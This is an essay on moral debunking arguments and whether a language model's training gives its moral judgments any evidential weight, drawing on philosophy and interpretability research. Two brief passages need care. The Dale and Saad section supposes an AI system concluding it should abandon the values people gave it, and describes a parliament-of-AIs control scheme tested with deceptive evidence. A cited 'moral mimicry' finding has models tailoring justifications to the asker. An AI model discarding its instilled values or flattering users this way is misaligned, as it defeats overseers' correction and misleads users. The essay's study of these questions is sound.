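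Carlsmith thinks Rosie has no idea what formula is in the envelope. Merkel's associations are not evidence about it, and it would be an amazing coincidence if the formula favored helium. Careful reflection won't help Rosie either, because it will only turn her helium intuitions into a more consistent plan for making helium.

Carlsmith then changes the case to test whether necessity would help her. If the envelope contains the same formula in every possible world, Rosie is no better off, just as Merkel's feeling that the billionth digit of pi is 9 would be no evidence that it is, though the digit could not have been different. Nor does it help if Rosie could not easily have had other attitudes, perhaps because the simulation only runs if she loves helium. Carlsmith thinks this just makes her ignorance more robust.

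Finally, suppose Rosie's attitudes and the envelope's contents are both fixed, and the envelope does say to maximize helium. Rosie is now right in every situation that could easily have arisen, so her belief is safe, at least if we ignore other questions that Ed might have settled in the same way. Carlsmith still thinks she is only lucky, and that she shouldn't expect to be right even if she is. He says she lacks the right kind of explanatory connection between her attitudes and the envelope. The connection can be indirect, since he allows that a witch who had set both would supply it.

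Carlsmith thinks we would be in Rosie's position if moral facts were non-natural and had no effects on the natural world. Like Street, he remarks that the problem isn't specific to evolution, since these facts would not have influenced any natural process that shaped our beliefs, including culture. He admits he has no worked-out theory of exactly which condition Rosie fails to meet.

### What a belief is worth as evidence

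Probability offers one way to say what is wrong with Rosie's attitudes. Suppose a process produces belief in some claim p with probability 0.9 if p is true, and also with probability 0.9 if p is false. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

P(belief | p is true) / P(belief | p is false) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

The new odds that p is true are the old odds multiplied by the probability that the process produces the belief if p is true, divided by the probability that it does so if p is false. If this ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the belief is no evidence for p. If the process produces the belief with probability 0.9 when p is true and 0.1 when it is false, the ratio is 9. Someone who began with even odds should now think p is 90% likely. Someone who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 9 to 4, which is about 69%.

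A ratio of 1 leaves p as likely as it was before, as an undercutting defeater should. A belief can have this ratio and still be safe. If p is a necessary truth and the process always produces belief in p, the belief could not have been false, but anyone who wasn't already sure of p would learn nothing from it. This is Rosie's situation in the last version of her case, and I think it is why her belief still seems undermined.

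If p is a necessary truth, the objective chance that it is false is zero, so it makes no sense to ask for the objective chance that people would believe it if it were false. Clarke-Doane and Baras use a related point against Street. If a moral truth has an objective probability of 1 and we were almost certain to believe it, then we were almost certain to believe the truth.

The probabilities therefore have to be epistemic, meaning that they measure how confident someone should be, given what they know. If you haven't calculated the billionth digit of pi, it is reasonable to give each digit a 10% chance. You can then estimate how likely a program is to print "9" if the digit is 9, and how likely if it isn't, by testing the program on digits you know. Ethics has no such set of known answers to test against, so a figure such as 0.9 or 0.1 would be a judgment about how the process works rather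 than a measurement.

Clarke-Doane and Baras say the dispute is over the epistemic probability of our moral beliefs, given their origin. A realist might claim that the ratio hardly matters because they were confident from the start that cruelty is wrong. Carlsmith considers the same argument on Rosie's behalf and replies that her confidence about helium seems to come from the intuitions that Ed's story discredits.

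Koon offers a reason, based on what the moral sense is for, to expect our moral beliefs to match the truth poorly. Things that evolution or a designer shaped for one task are usually useless for most others. Hearts, for example, pump blood but can't do arithmetic. In Koon's story about an artifact, a physicist gives Pete a clicking black box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. The manufacturer then tells him that it is a metronome they threw away because it couldn't keep time. Pete should stop trusting the clicks, even though he doesn't know what a morphic resonance field is or whether any exist.

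This is only a statistical rule, and more specific knowledge can override it. Tree bark evolved to protect trees, so you wouldn't expect it to cure a headache unless you knew that willow bark contains the compound from which chemists derived aspirin. People know much more about how developers train language models than about how human morality evolved, so the rule may matter less for models.

### A missing explanation

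On the fourth reading, a belief is undermined if the facts play no part in explaining it. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke, 2020) gives the example of someone who consults a magic 8-ball to find out who has a crush on them. Once they realize that the facts about crushes have no influence on the toy's answers, they should give up the beliefs it led them to. Most philosophers would say this is because the answers are unreliable. Korman and Locke argue that the lack of an explanatory connection to the facts undermines the beliefs directly, whether or not it also shows that they are unsafe or unreliable.

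If Korman and Locke are right, realists can't concede that moral facts don't explain a moral belief and then use other moral beliefs to argue that it is safe, because the concession has already undermined those other beliefs. They conclude that realists must hold that moral facts do explain our moral beliefs.

Clarke-Doane and Baras think ordinary cases have misled us about whether a belief is undermined when the facts play no part in explaining it. If you hallucinate a glass of water, the water plays no part in explaining your belief, but they think the belief is undermined because hallucinating is a very unreliable way to find out about water. They add that an explanatory connection can exist without supporting the belief. A logical truth follows from everything, including any explanation of why you believe it, but your belief is still undermined if you hold it because an authority flipped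 a coin.

They are right that not just any connection is enough. But the last version of Rosie's case suggests safety isn't enough either. The likelihood ratio handles both cases, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the logical truth was, and Merkel would have thought of helium whatever the envelope contained. An explanatory connection seems to matter because it usually makes someone more likely to hold a belief if it is true than if it is false. Korman and Locke would disagree, since they think the connection matters in its own right.

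### Evidence that you are unreliable

All this leaves open how you should respond to evidence that your judgment may be unreliable. Such evidence is called higher-order evidence because it is about your ability to judge a question, not the question itself. Koon argues that the success of debunking depends largely on what the right response is.

Koon's main example is Alex, whose colleague tells him that she has spiked his coffee with a drug. Half the people who take it hallucinate geese for a day or two. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He concludes that the drug can't have affected him, because he is actually seeing geese, and if he were hallucinating he would only be imagining them. That is plainly bad reasoning, even if the geese are real.

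Calibrationism is the view that your confidence should reflect how reliable you have reason to think you are. Under its independence requirement, when you have evidence that a faculty may be unreliable, you must set aside the beliefs it produces while assessing its reliability. Alex can't use the geese to show that he is sober. Similarly, Koon thinks realists can't use their conviction that cruelty is wrong to show that evolution gave them a reliable moral sense, however obvious the conviction feels. A chatbot that vouches for its own moral judgment has the same problem if the same training produced both the judgment and the assurance.

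The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that if we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have nothing to compare them with and so can't tell whether they are unreliable. Koon replies that in the metronome case, Pete could suspend judgment about morphic resonance fields and still notice that he had no reason to trust the box. Koon also denies that the principle leads to general scepticism, because it requires positive evidence that a faculty is unreliable, not just a lack of independent proof that it works.

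Korman and Locke would let realists rely on more. They think everyone starts out entitled to trust their moral beliefs, just as they are entitled to trust memory, and that a ban on using disputed beliefs would let a single sceptic rule out all of them. In their view, realists lose this entitlement only if they concede that moral facts don't explain their moral beliefs.

Koon considers the independence requirement the least secure part of the argument. Thomas Kelly's rival "total evidence" view has no such requirement, so people can weigh their original evidence together with the evidence that they are unreliable. Koon has no decisive argument against this view, but notes that even if it is right, evidence of unreliability will often defeat a belief. A realist who accepts Kelly's view might reasonably keep the conviction that cruelty is wrong, if the original evidence for it is strong enough,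 while giving up moral beliefs with weaker original evidence.

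## Restating the argument for concepts shaped by training

Kahane's two premises need only small changes to cover the chatbot that says it is wrong to torment a dog. The training version of the argument runs:

1. The training objective, applied to the text and ratings that developers supplied, explains why the model has its moral concepts and makes its moral judgments.
2. The objective does not select for moral truth. Training would have favored the same concepts and judgments whatever the stance-independent moral facts were.
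3. So the presence of these concepts and judgments in the model is no evidence of moral truth as realists conceive it.

Premise 1 mentions the text and ratings because the training objective alone explains very little. Developers who used the same objective to train a model on the writings of a slave-owning society would presumably get one that defended slavery.

Premise 2 is consistent with training favoring some true judgments. If cruelty is wrong and most writers say so, training on their writing favors a true judgment, but only because it is common. A realist can reject premise 2 by holding that people noticed moral truths and wrote them down. The judgments training favors would then depend on moral truths, by way of what people wrote.

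The conclusion here is about whether a model's moral judgments are evidence of moral truth, whereas Kahane's argument concludes that a belief is unjustified. This lets a user ask how much weight to give a model's judgment without settling whether a chatbot's beliefs can be justified at all. The conclusion also applies only to moral truth as realists understand it. If Street is right that moral truth depends on our attitudes, it makes sense to look for it in trillions of words in which people express their attitudes.

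### Judgments, concepts and an inference people make

Someone using this argument might be attacking the model's moral judgments, its concept of wrongness, or an inference people draw from the fact that the model learned the concept. Each attack needs a different reading of premise 2.

The debunker can best challenge the model's judgments with the likelihood ratio, by arguing that the model was just as likely to condemn cruelty whether or not cruelty is wrong. Safety is little help here, because a model trained on human writing could hardly have judged otherwise. It is more useful for questions that divide people, such as whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The model's answer is unsafe if a slightly different mix of training text or a different group of raters would have reversed it, which developers can test by experiment.

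A debunker who targets the model's concept of wrongness claims that wrongness plays no part in explaining why the model sorts acts as it does. The other readings of the debunking argument don't apply directly, because they are about how someone comes to believe something true or false, and a concept can't be true or false.

According to this argument, the model developed a concept of wrongness because the concept helped it predict text. The argument's next premise is that a concept that helps with prediction must track something real. It concludes that wrongness is a real property and that the model's concept tracks it.

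The second step is reasonable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that a model which compresses its data efficiently must have internal variables that correlate with variables in the process that generated the data. But for a language model, that process is people writing. A model will predict the records of seventeenth-century witch trials better if it has a concept of a witch, and horoscopes better if it has a concept of the typical Sagittarius. Both concepts track something real, whom people called witches and what astrologers say about Sagittarians, but neither is evidence that witchcraft exists or that the stars influence people.

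To block the inference, the debunker needs only a modest claim about probability. Let "useful" mean that a concept of wrongness helps a model predict a given body of text. Then:

P(useful | the text, moral facts) = P(useful | the text, no moral facts)

Once we know what people wrote, the usefulness of the concept is no further evidence about whether there are moral facts. This holds even if people wrote what they did because they had grasped moral truths. A realist who thinks they had may have a good argument from human writing to moral facts, but the model's success does not strengthen that argument. The inference from usefulness is therefore the easiest of these targets to debunk, and debunking it need not discredit any of the model's judgments.

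### How a concept can be debunked

The concept of wrongness, like the concept of a dog, can't sensibly be called false, but Joyce held that undermining a concept undermines every belief that contains it, apart from beliefs such as "there is no such thing". *Debunking Concepts* (Queloz 2023) explains how this works in the case of Joyce's concept pill. Ordinary beliefs about Napoleon commit the believer to the claim that he existed. Learning about the pill removes the support for that claim, and therefore for the other beliefs.

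Queloz argues that this is only one way to debunk a concept. He distinguishes several faults that a concept's history might bring to light:

- The concept refers to nothing. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things, is the standard example.
- Using the concept presupposes something false, as slurs presuppose that their targets are contemptible.
- The concept matches nothing in the structure of the world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain time and to blue things observed after it. Plenty of things are grue, but the concept groups them badly.
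- The concept serves a purpose that we don't share or that we object to.

Whether a model's concept of wrongness refers to anything depends on how a state inside a model comes to be about something. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) combines two conditions common in theories of mental content. The state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and natural selection preserved them because they did. This function makes error possible, because a neuron that fires when there is no edge fails to perform it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that training can also supply such functions, because it is a form of selection through learning.

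These conditions pose a problem for the realist. The model's "wrongness" direction lowered its prediction errors by carrying information about which acts writers condemn, so its function is plausibly to represent which acts those are. If so, the concept refers to a real property, the property of being condemned by writers. The model's judgments might then be accurate without being about wrongness as realists understand it.

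The same reasoning applies to people. If moral facts are non-natural and have no effects, no brain state carries information about them either, so on this theory no human has a concept of non-natural wrongness. Non-naturalists will take that as a reason to reject the theory for moral concepts, and a debunker who relies on it can't limit the argument to models.

Another account of reference is more favorable to models. You can refer to Napoleon without having met him because your use of the name goes back, through teachers and books, to people who had. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes how several philosophers have extended this idea to language models, which are trained on words that people were already using to refer to things. On this account, a model's word "wrong" refers to whatever our word refers to. Rhee adds that the historical chain doesn't explain how a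 model uses the inherited word. So the account gives the realist only limited help, because a model could refer to wrongness and still be badly mistaken about which acts are wrong.

The concept might refer to something but group acts poorly, as "grue" does with colored things. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan suggested that a concept's history can threaten its fit with the world. Queloz develops this as a version of safety: the process that produced a concept is suspect if it could easily have produced a badly fitting one. Writers often condemn murder, tax evasion and bad table manners in similar tones, so training might easily produce a concept that fails to distinguish them. The moral directions that Yu and colleagues found separated moral content from breaches of convention, but in the worst case only slightly better than chance.

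Some realists answer that wrongness is what the philosopher David Lewis called a reference magnet, a property so natural or unified that our words refer to it even if we use them a little inaccurately. If they are right, a model that sorts acts roughly correctly might have a concept of wrongness itself. Queloz replies that tracing a concept's history may show that what it picks out has no such unity. Christmas, for example, is a mixture of customs with little in common except their history.

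Researchers can check some of this directly. Beckmann and Queloz describe a test by Templeton and colleagues of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages and in pictures, but it could still have been a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. So they also checked that it activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge. A similar test could distinguish a feature for wrongness from one for rudeness or illegality. Distinguishing it from a feature for what people think is wrong would require examples of acts that are wrong although nobody thinks so, and nobody can supply those.

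The last fault on Queloz's list is ethical. He suggests asking who would have needed a concept, given their concerns, abilities and circumstances. Some social scientists think that the concept of honor helped people who had no police and whose cattle were easy to steal, because a reputation for avenging small thefts deterred thieves. People with banks and courts have less use for it. Queloz also imagines a young woman who decides that the concept of chastity mainly serves men who want to control women. She can still think that claims about who is chaste are true and justified while refusing to live by them.

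A model's concept of wrongness began as an aid to predicting text, but someone asking for moral advice needs it for a different purpose. This is a weak reason for caution. Queloz points out that people often put old concepts to new uses, and developers do the same when they turn a text predictor into an adviser. The ethical criticism is also not about whether the model's moral judgments are true, so it can't support the training version of the debunking argument.

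### Where training differs from natural selection

Natural selection works on a population of organisms that vary and compete, whereas a training run repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters. In this respect, training is more like an animal's learning than a species' evolution. This difference does little to protect the model's judgments, because the debunking argument depends on whether feedback depends on the truth, not on how many learners receive it. If anything, the difference helps the debunker. Street had to argue that selection acted on inherited tendencies, which then influenced judgments through culture and reflection. Training directly adjusts the parameters that produce the judgments, so the debunker doesn't have to defend an intermediate step.

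Developers choose the training objective, whereas nobody chose natural selection's. This difference could matter a great deal, since a developer who cares about moral truth might resemble the careful manufacturer of Joyce's pill, who first checked the histories to learn who won at Waterloo. But developers have only their own moral beliefs and other people's to go on, so their good intentions connect the objective to the moral facts only if some of those beliefs are already connected to those facts.

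Designing a system to show a sign of something can also make that sign less trustworthy. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we may assume sophisticated aliens are conscious, because otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky. They think this assumption doesn't hold for systems designed to mimic the superficial features associated with consciousness. Similarly, if an alien species independently came to condemn cruelty, realists could cite its agreement with us as some evidence that cruelty is wrong. That agreement can be weaker evidence when it comes from a system built to reproduce human writing, because its builders were aiming for it.

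The most important difference is that a model's training data includes sermons, court judgments, apologies and arguments about animal rights, whereas our ancestors' surroundings contained fires, predators and relatives but no moral philosophy. If any of that writing reflects moral insight, the model may pick some of it up, and premise 2 is then false as it stands. This reply is harder to make against the evolutionary argument, because natural selection did not draw on anyone's moral discoveries. The debunker can still ask why anyone should credit the writers with insight, which brings back Street's original argument about people.

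Finally, as Beckmann and Queloz note, researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the training histories and internal operations of language models in a way that is impossible with brains. Levy and Levy complained that evolutionary debunkers offer little evidence for their causal premise. Someone defending premise 1 can seek such evidence by training a second model on different text and seeing whether its moral judgments change. But researchers can vary only the text, the ratings and the objective. They can't rerun training in a world where cruelty is morally permissible, so experiments bear on premise 2 only indirectly, by showing how the training signal depends on people's opinions.

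### Does the history leave anything else to explain?

People already use training histories to argue that language models have no minds. Grzankowski and colleagues call these etiological arguments, meaning arguments from causes, and divide them into two kinds. A superfluity argument is that training fully explains some behavior, so we don't need to suppose a mental state behind it. For example, a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences will produce such descriptions, whether or not it experiences anything. An exclusion argument is that the history is of the wrong kind, which rules out the mental state as an explanation. The computational linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued along these lines that models can't understand language, because their training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

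Grzankowski and colleagues set two tests for a superfluity argument. The debunking explanation has to compete with the mental one, so that accepting it means rejecting the mental one, and it has to be the better explanation. They think such arguments pass less often than people assume.

The objection that a model "only predicts text" seems to fail the first test as a reason to deny that it grasps the concept of cruelty. We can explain why someone raised an arm by describing their neurons or by saying that they wanted to ask a question, and few people think the first explanation refutes the second. Describing a model's training likewise doesn't rule out that it grasps a concept, since grasping the concept may be how it came to predict well. Beckmann and Queloz make a related point, that we can infer little from a training objective about how a model meets it. They cite small models that seemed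 for a long time only to memorize examples and then, with the same objective, abruptly began to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside.

On the second test, "it only predicts text" does poorly because it fits anything a model might do. It explains a right answer about cruelty as well as a wrong one, so it gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. The hypothesis that the model grasps the concept predicts, for example, that it will recognize cruelty in an unfamiliar setting. The debunking explanation is therefore simpler but much less informative.

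More specific rival explanations do better on both tests. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) responds to an earlier finding that models' moral judgments closely resembled people's. It argues that the scenarios used wording that was common in the training data, so models could have matched people's answers without judging as people do. This explanation competes with the claim that models simulate human moral psychology, and it predicts that the resemblance will break down when researchers subtly reword the scenarios. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposed its "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis to explain patterns it had already found, so those patterns don't test it independently. Researchers could test it on new models: if it is right, their moral language should also fail to match some of their choices. The paper also found that every model's reasoning was far more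 uniform across dilemmas than people's is, as one might expect of a learned way of talking. Yu and colleagues cite work on a third possibility, "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

In a 2026 *Nature* article on moral competence, Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and their co-authors use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They recommend adversarial tests to distinguish imitation from understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that a single failure doesn't show that a capacity is missing, so the results of such tests need careful interpretation. They discuss an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has died in a crash, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.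 Models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, although they know it was Noah.

The training version is also a superfluity argument, this time about a moral fact. If the model condemns cruelty because writers do, we supposedly don't need the wrongness of cruelty to explain why it does. But both explanations can be true. If writers condemn cruelty because it is wrong, then its wrongness helps explain why the model condemns it too, and the writers' influence on the model is the last step in that explanation.

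However, the training version does better on the second test than its counterpart about minds. Suppose a researcher knows everything about a model's training text. Learning that the model grasps a concept of cruelty would help her predict what it will say about new cases, but also learning that cruelty really is wrong would not improve her predictions. Adding moral facts makes the explanation more complex and no more informative, unless we need those facts to explain why people wrote what they did.

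Grzankowski and colleagues accept that one etiological argument, the one about reports of experience, plausibly creates real competition. That argument does not carry over to moral claims, even if a model also repeats those because people write them. A model's report of pain is poor evidence that the model is in pain, though the many human reports behind it are good evidence that people feel pain. The claim that cruelty is wrong is more like a model's claim that burns hurt people, since neither is about the model's own condition. The claim about burns is second-hand but still worth believing. To discredit the model's moral claims, a debunker has to discredit the human claims they came from or show that training distorted them.

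An exclusion argument about morality would say that nothing with a model's history could have moral concepts, perhaps because having them requires having cared about someone or felt guilt. Grzankowski and colleagues think the prospects for exclusion arguments are bleak, since each depends on a disputed theory of what the relevant mental state requires. The moral version has the same problem, because philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who feels no guilt or sympathy could still understand what "wrong" means.

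### Debunking the values that developers choose

Dale and Saad ask which values AI systems should act on, and explicitly set aside which values they should represent internally. Their main claim is that evolutionary debunking arguments bear on this choice because such arguments support changing human values, which developers commonly take as the standard.

In the most extreme case, evolution has left all our values incurably mistaken, and we can't make a reasonable guess about what to aim at. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not avoid the problem, because that decision would also rest on a suspect value judgment. Dale and Saad take narrower arguments more seriously. Suppose people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. If developers had excluded the preferences of digital minds because of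 this bias, they would have to reconsider. Debunking could also affect whose preferences developers should count and which ways of combining preferences are fair.

The evolutionary argument starts from the effect of evolution on people, while the training version starts from the effect of training on a model, so either could succeed without the other. Suppose concern for all sentient creatures survives every debunking argument and developers choose it as their target. The model might still learn a concept of suffering that reflects what writers tend to write about, and so overlook fish. Developers might also choose a value that the evolutionary argument discredits, and the model might learn it exactly as they intended.

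Both arguments apply when a model thinks about its own values. Dale and Saad expect capable systems to encounter debunking arguments eventually, and think hiding them would be futile. A system that responds to such arguments will also know that people helped to select its values, and that people often influence the values of others in ways that have nothing to do with truth. It might conclude that it should abandon what people taught it. The training version of the argument doesn't support that conclusion. At most, it gives a model reason to be less confident in its moral judgments, and it doesn't favor any other set of values.

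Dale and Saad would rather have systems that change their values too little in response to these arguments than too much. A bad response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, and even a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with varied outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. If an argument misled some members, the usual result would then be inaction, which people could correct later. To test the parliament, they suggest showing its members fabricated evidence that the badness of premature death is an evolutionary illusion, then asking them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person would be fictional, but the members would not know that. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

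The training version of the argument reveals a weakness in the simplest form of this plan, where all the members are copies of one model that developers have fine-tuned to hold different moral theories. The copies would still share any fault their concept of harm acquired in pretraining, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' training data, which would help only if the different texts didn't share the fault.

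## Predicting human text as a selection pressure

Copies of one model would share a fault from pretraining because the same objective produced all of them. That objective is simple enough to write down, so we can work out what it favors. Street had no such formula for natural selection and had to infer its effects from what probably helped our ancestors.

### What lowers the loss

At each position in the training text, the software checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It takes the logarithm of that probability and reverses the sign. The average over all N positions is the loss, which training reduces:

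loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the sum, a probability of 0.5 about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the sum. A model can't avoid them by giving every token a high probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. It does best by giving each token a probability that matches how often that token occurs in that context.

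Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the optimal pretrained model would match the distribution of its training text, though learning that distribution perfectly would take an impractical amount of text. They also explain why real models tend to get the overall proportions right. If a model gave some group of likely continuations too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so training tends to remove such errors.

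Suppose that a corpus contains many sentences passing judgment on some practice, and that 95% of them condemn it. Assume for now that nothing earlier in the text helps to predict which ones do. If the model gives condemnation a probability of q, its average loss on the word that settles the matter is

−0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q)

The model's expected loss is lowest when the probability q it assigns to condemnation satisfies 0.95/q = 0.05/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.95 and a loss of about 0.20. The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.24 at q = 0.99. So a model that became almost certain of condemnation would predict worse than one that reproduced the 95% figure, even if the practice really is wrong.

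The formula includes how often writers condemn the practice, but not whether they are right to. If the practice is harmless and most of the writers are prejudiced, the best value of q is still 0.95, and the best predictor gives the dissenting view a probability of 0.05 even if only the dissenters are right. Kalai and colleagues say much the same about factual errors, which are common in large corpora and which pretrained models may repeat. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 completed "the best type of pet is a" with "dog" 59.49% of the time, "cat" 18.74% and "horse" 0.72%. These percentages are not evidence about which pet is best.

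The training objective would have rewarded the same prediction whatever the writers' reasons for condemning the practice, even if, as a realist may say, they condemned it because it is wrong.

### What people say, who says it and where

The earlier text usually does help to predict the judgment. Suppose that 95% of the judgments come from newspapers, which condemn the practice 99% of the time, and the other 5% come from participants' memoirs, which condemn it only 19% of the time. The overall rate of condemnation is still 95%. But a model that can tell a newspaper from a memoir can assign condemnation a probability of 0.99 in newspapers and 0.19 in memoirs, which lowers its average loss from 0.20 to about 0.08. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for working out who is writing, for whom and in what setting, as well as what people say on average.

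Models have learned a good deal about everyday social norms. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate some of these were, from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings. Three later models were more accurate than between 96% and 99% of the participants.

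The comparison favors the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated an average. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people gave it 6.4. All of these models were also trained further after pretraining, so pretraining may not explain all of their accuracy. Still, their predictions clearly reflect a lot of information about what Americans approve of.

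The debunking argument doesn't undermine this knowledge of people's opinions. If Americans had thought it fine to shout at a job interview, they would have written about interviews differently, and a model trained on their writing would have estimated their opinion differently. The model is therefore much more likely to believe that they disapprove of shouting if they do than if they don't. By the likelihood-ratio test, its belief is good evidence of what they think.

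The knowledge is much patchier where people write less. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

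The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss cultural differences more openly when vulgarity is involved. One would expect this from a process that responds to what people write, which is only part of what they think. But the study can't distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has it but doesn't use it when prompted.

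These results concern claims such as "most Americans think this is wrong", but the debunker challenges claims such as "this is wrong". A model learns to make both kinds of claim from the same text. Its accuracy on the first kind supports its claims of the second kind only if people's opinions are some guide to moral truth, or if learning to predict those opinions taught the model more than the opinions themselves.

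### Why a tally of opinions isn't enough

Suppose a narrator describes someone pressing a sleeping roommate's thumb to her phone to unlock it and read her messages. Perhaps no sentence in the training text describes this exact act, so a model that only counted past verdicts would have no basis for predicting what comes next. A model with a representation of consent could predict that the narrator is about to condemn the act. The same representation would help with text about medical experiments, borrowed cars and secret recordings, so learning this one distinction lowers the loss on many sentences.

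Nothing about a person lets you work out their birthday, so a model has to memorize each one separately. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Moral verdicts are much more regular than birthdays, because people tend to condemn acts that have features in common. The more regular the verdicts are, the more a model's predictions improve when it learns those features instead of memorizing verdicts.

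Predicting human text can reward a model for tracking facts as well as opinions, such as whether someone in a story is in pain or agreed to what happened. A moral naturalist who identifies wrongness with some combination of such facts will find this encouraging. But the training text also determines which features are worth representing and how much weight each one gets. If the writers believed that contact with a lower caste pollutes people, a compact representation of pollution would predict their verdicts on new cases just as efficiently.

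A model might also extend a principle further than the writers of its training text did. Suppose most of those writers condemn inflicting pain for profit but defend slavery. A model that had learned the general principle would at first predict that they condemn slavery too. Each defense of slavery would raise the loss, and training would adjust the model until it had learned the exception. So where a sound principle conflicts with the writers' verdicts, pretraining favors predicting the verdicts. It leaves the model's extension of the principle uncorrected only in cases the writers never discussed.

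A model that learns the exception still keeps the principle, because it needs the principle for other cases and to predict what the few abolitionists in the corpus wrote. The model may therefore represent the better view quite accurately as a minority view, but nothing in the training objective distinguishes it as better.

### What researchers have found inside models

The directions that Yu and colleagues found for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity are evidence that models do form representations of this kind. They studied seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. To measure how well a direction separated moral texts from texts about social conventions, they scored each text by how far its activations pointed in that direction. They then divided the distance between the two sets of scores by the typical spread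 within each set.

This figure ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the 35 combinations of pretrained model and moral concern, measured at the layer of each model where the separation was greatest. The two sets of scores overlap almost completely at 0.16 and still overlap a good deal at 0.71. Authority was generally the easiest concern to separate and loyalty the hardest.

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many narrower features. Some features linked to care made sense, with one group responding to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. Other features are harder to see as moral. One "care" feature responded to descriptions of low-calorie food, and one "authority" feature to job titles such as "assistant professor".

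Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how such directions are related. He trained probes for six moral concerns on three models that had only been pretrained. The average cosine similarity was 0.26 between the moral directions and 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts (1 means that two directions are identical, 0 that they are unrelated). The moral directions therefore overlap but remain distinct, as one would expect if a model reused part of one representation for several concerns. This pattern appeared early in pretraining. The study is small, with 32 pairs of training sentences for each concern, and he acknowledges that the shared part might be emotional intensity rather than morality.

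Reading a distinction from a model's activations is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorizing which words go with which label. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels and testing whether the probe learns those equally well. Even if the distinction is real, the model may not use it, which is why the steering experiments by Yu and colleagues matter. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), models can encode grammatical properties that their task never requires.

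A representation that affects moral answers may not be specifically moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied prompts that the model has to complete, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". This example concerns a moral matter, calls for a verdict on what someone did, and includes the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

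To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of the evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers had already identified ten attention heads in each of 14 models that affected moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers copied each head's output for one phrase into the model as it processed the other phrase in the pair, and measured how much the answer changed.

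The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other standards, with a ratio between the two shares of 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The models use these heads. When Liga and colleagues removed them, the difference the models made between acceptable and unacceptable acts on a separate ethics test shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they removed ten random heads. By contrast, the narrower features that had looked moral responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically".

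The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked which standard applied to a pair, they chose the same one as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the information about which standard applied weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%. These models seem to judge theft and rudeness with largely the same mechanisms, and information about which standard applies seems to make only a small difference.

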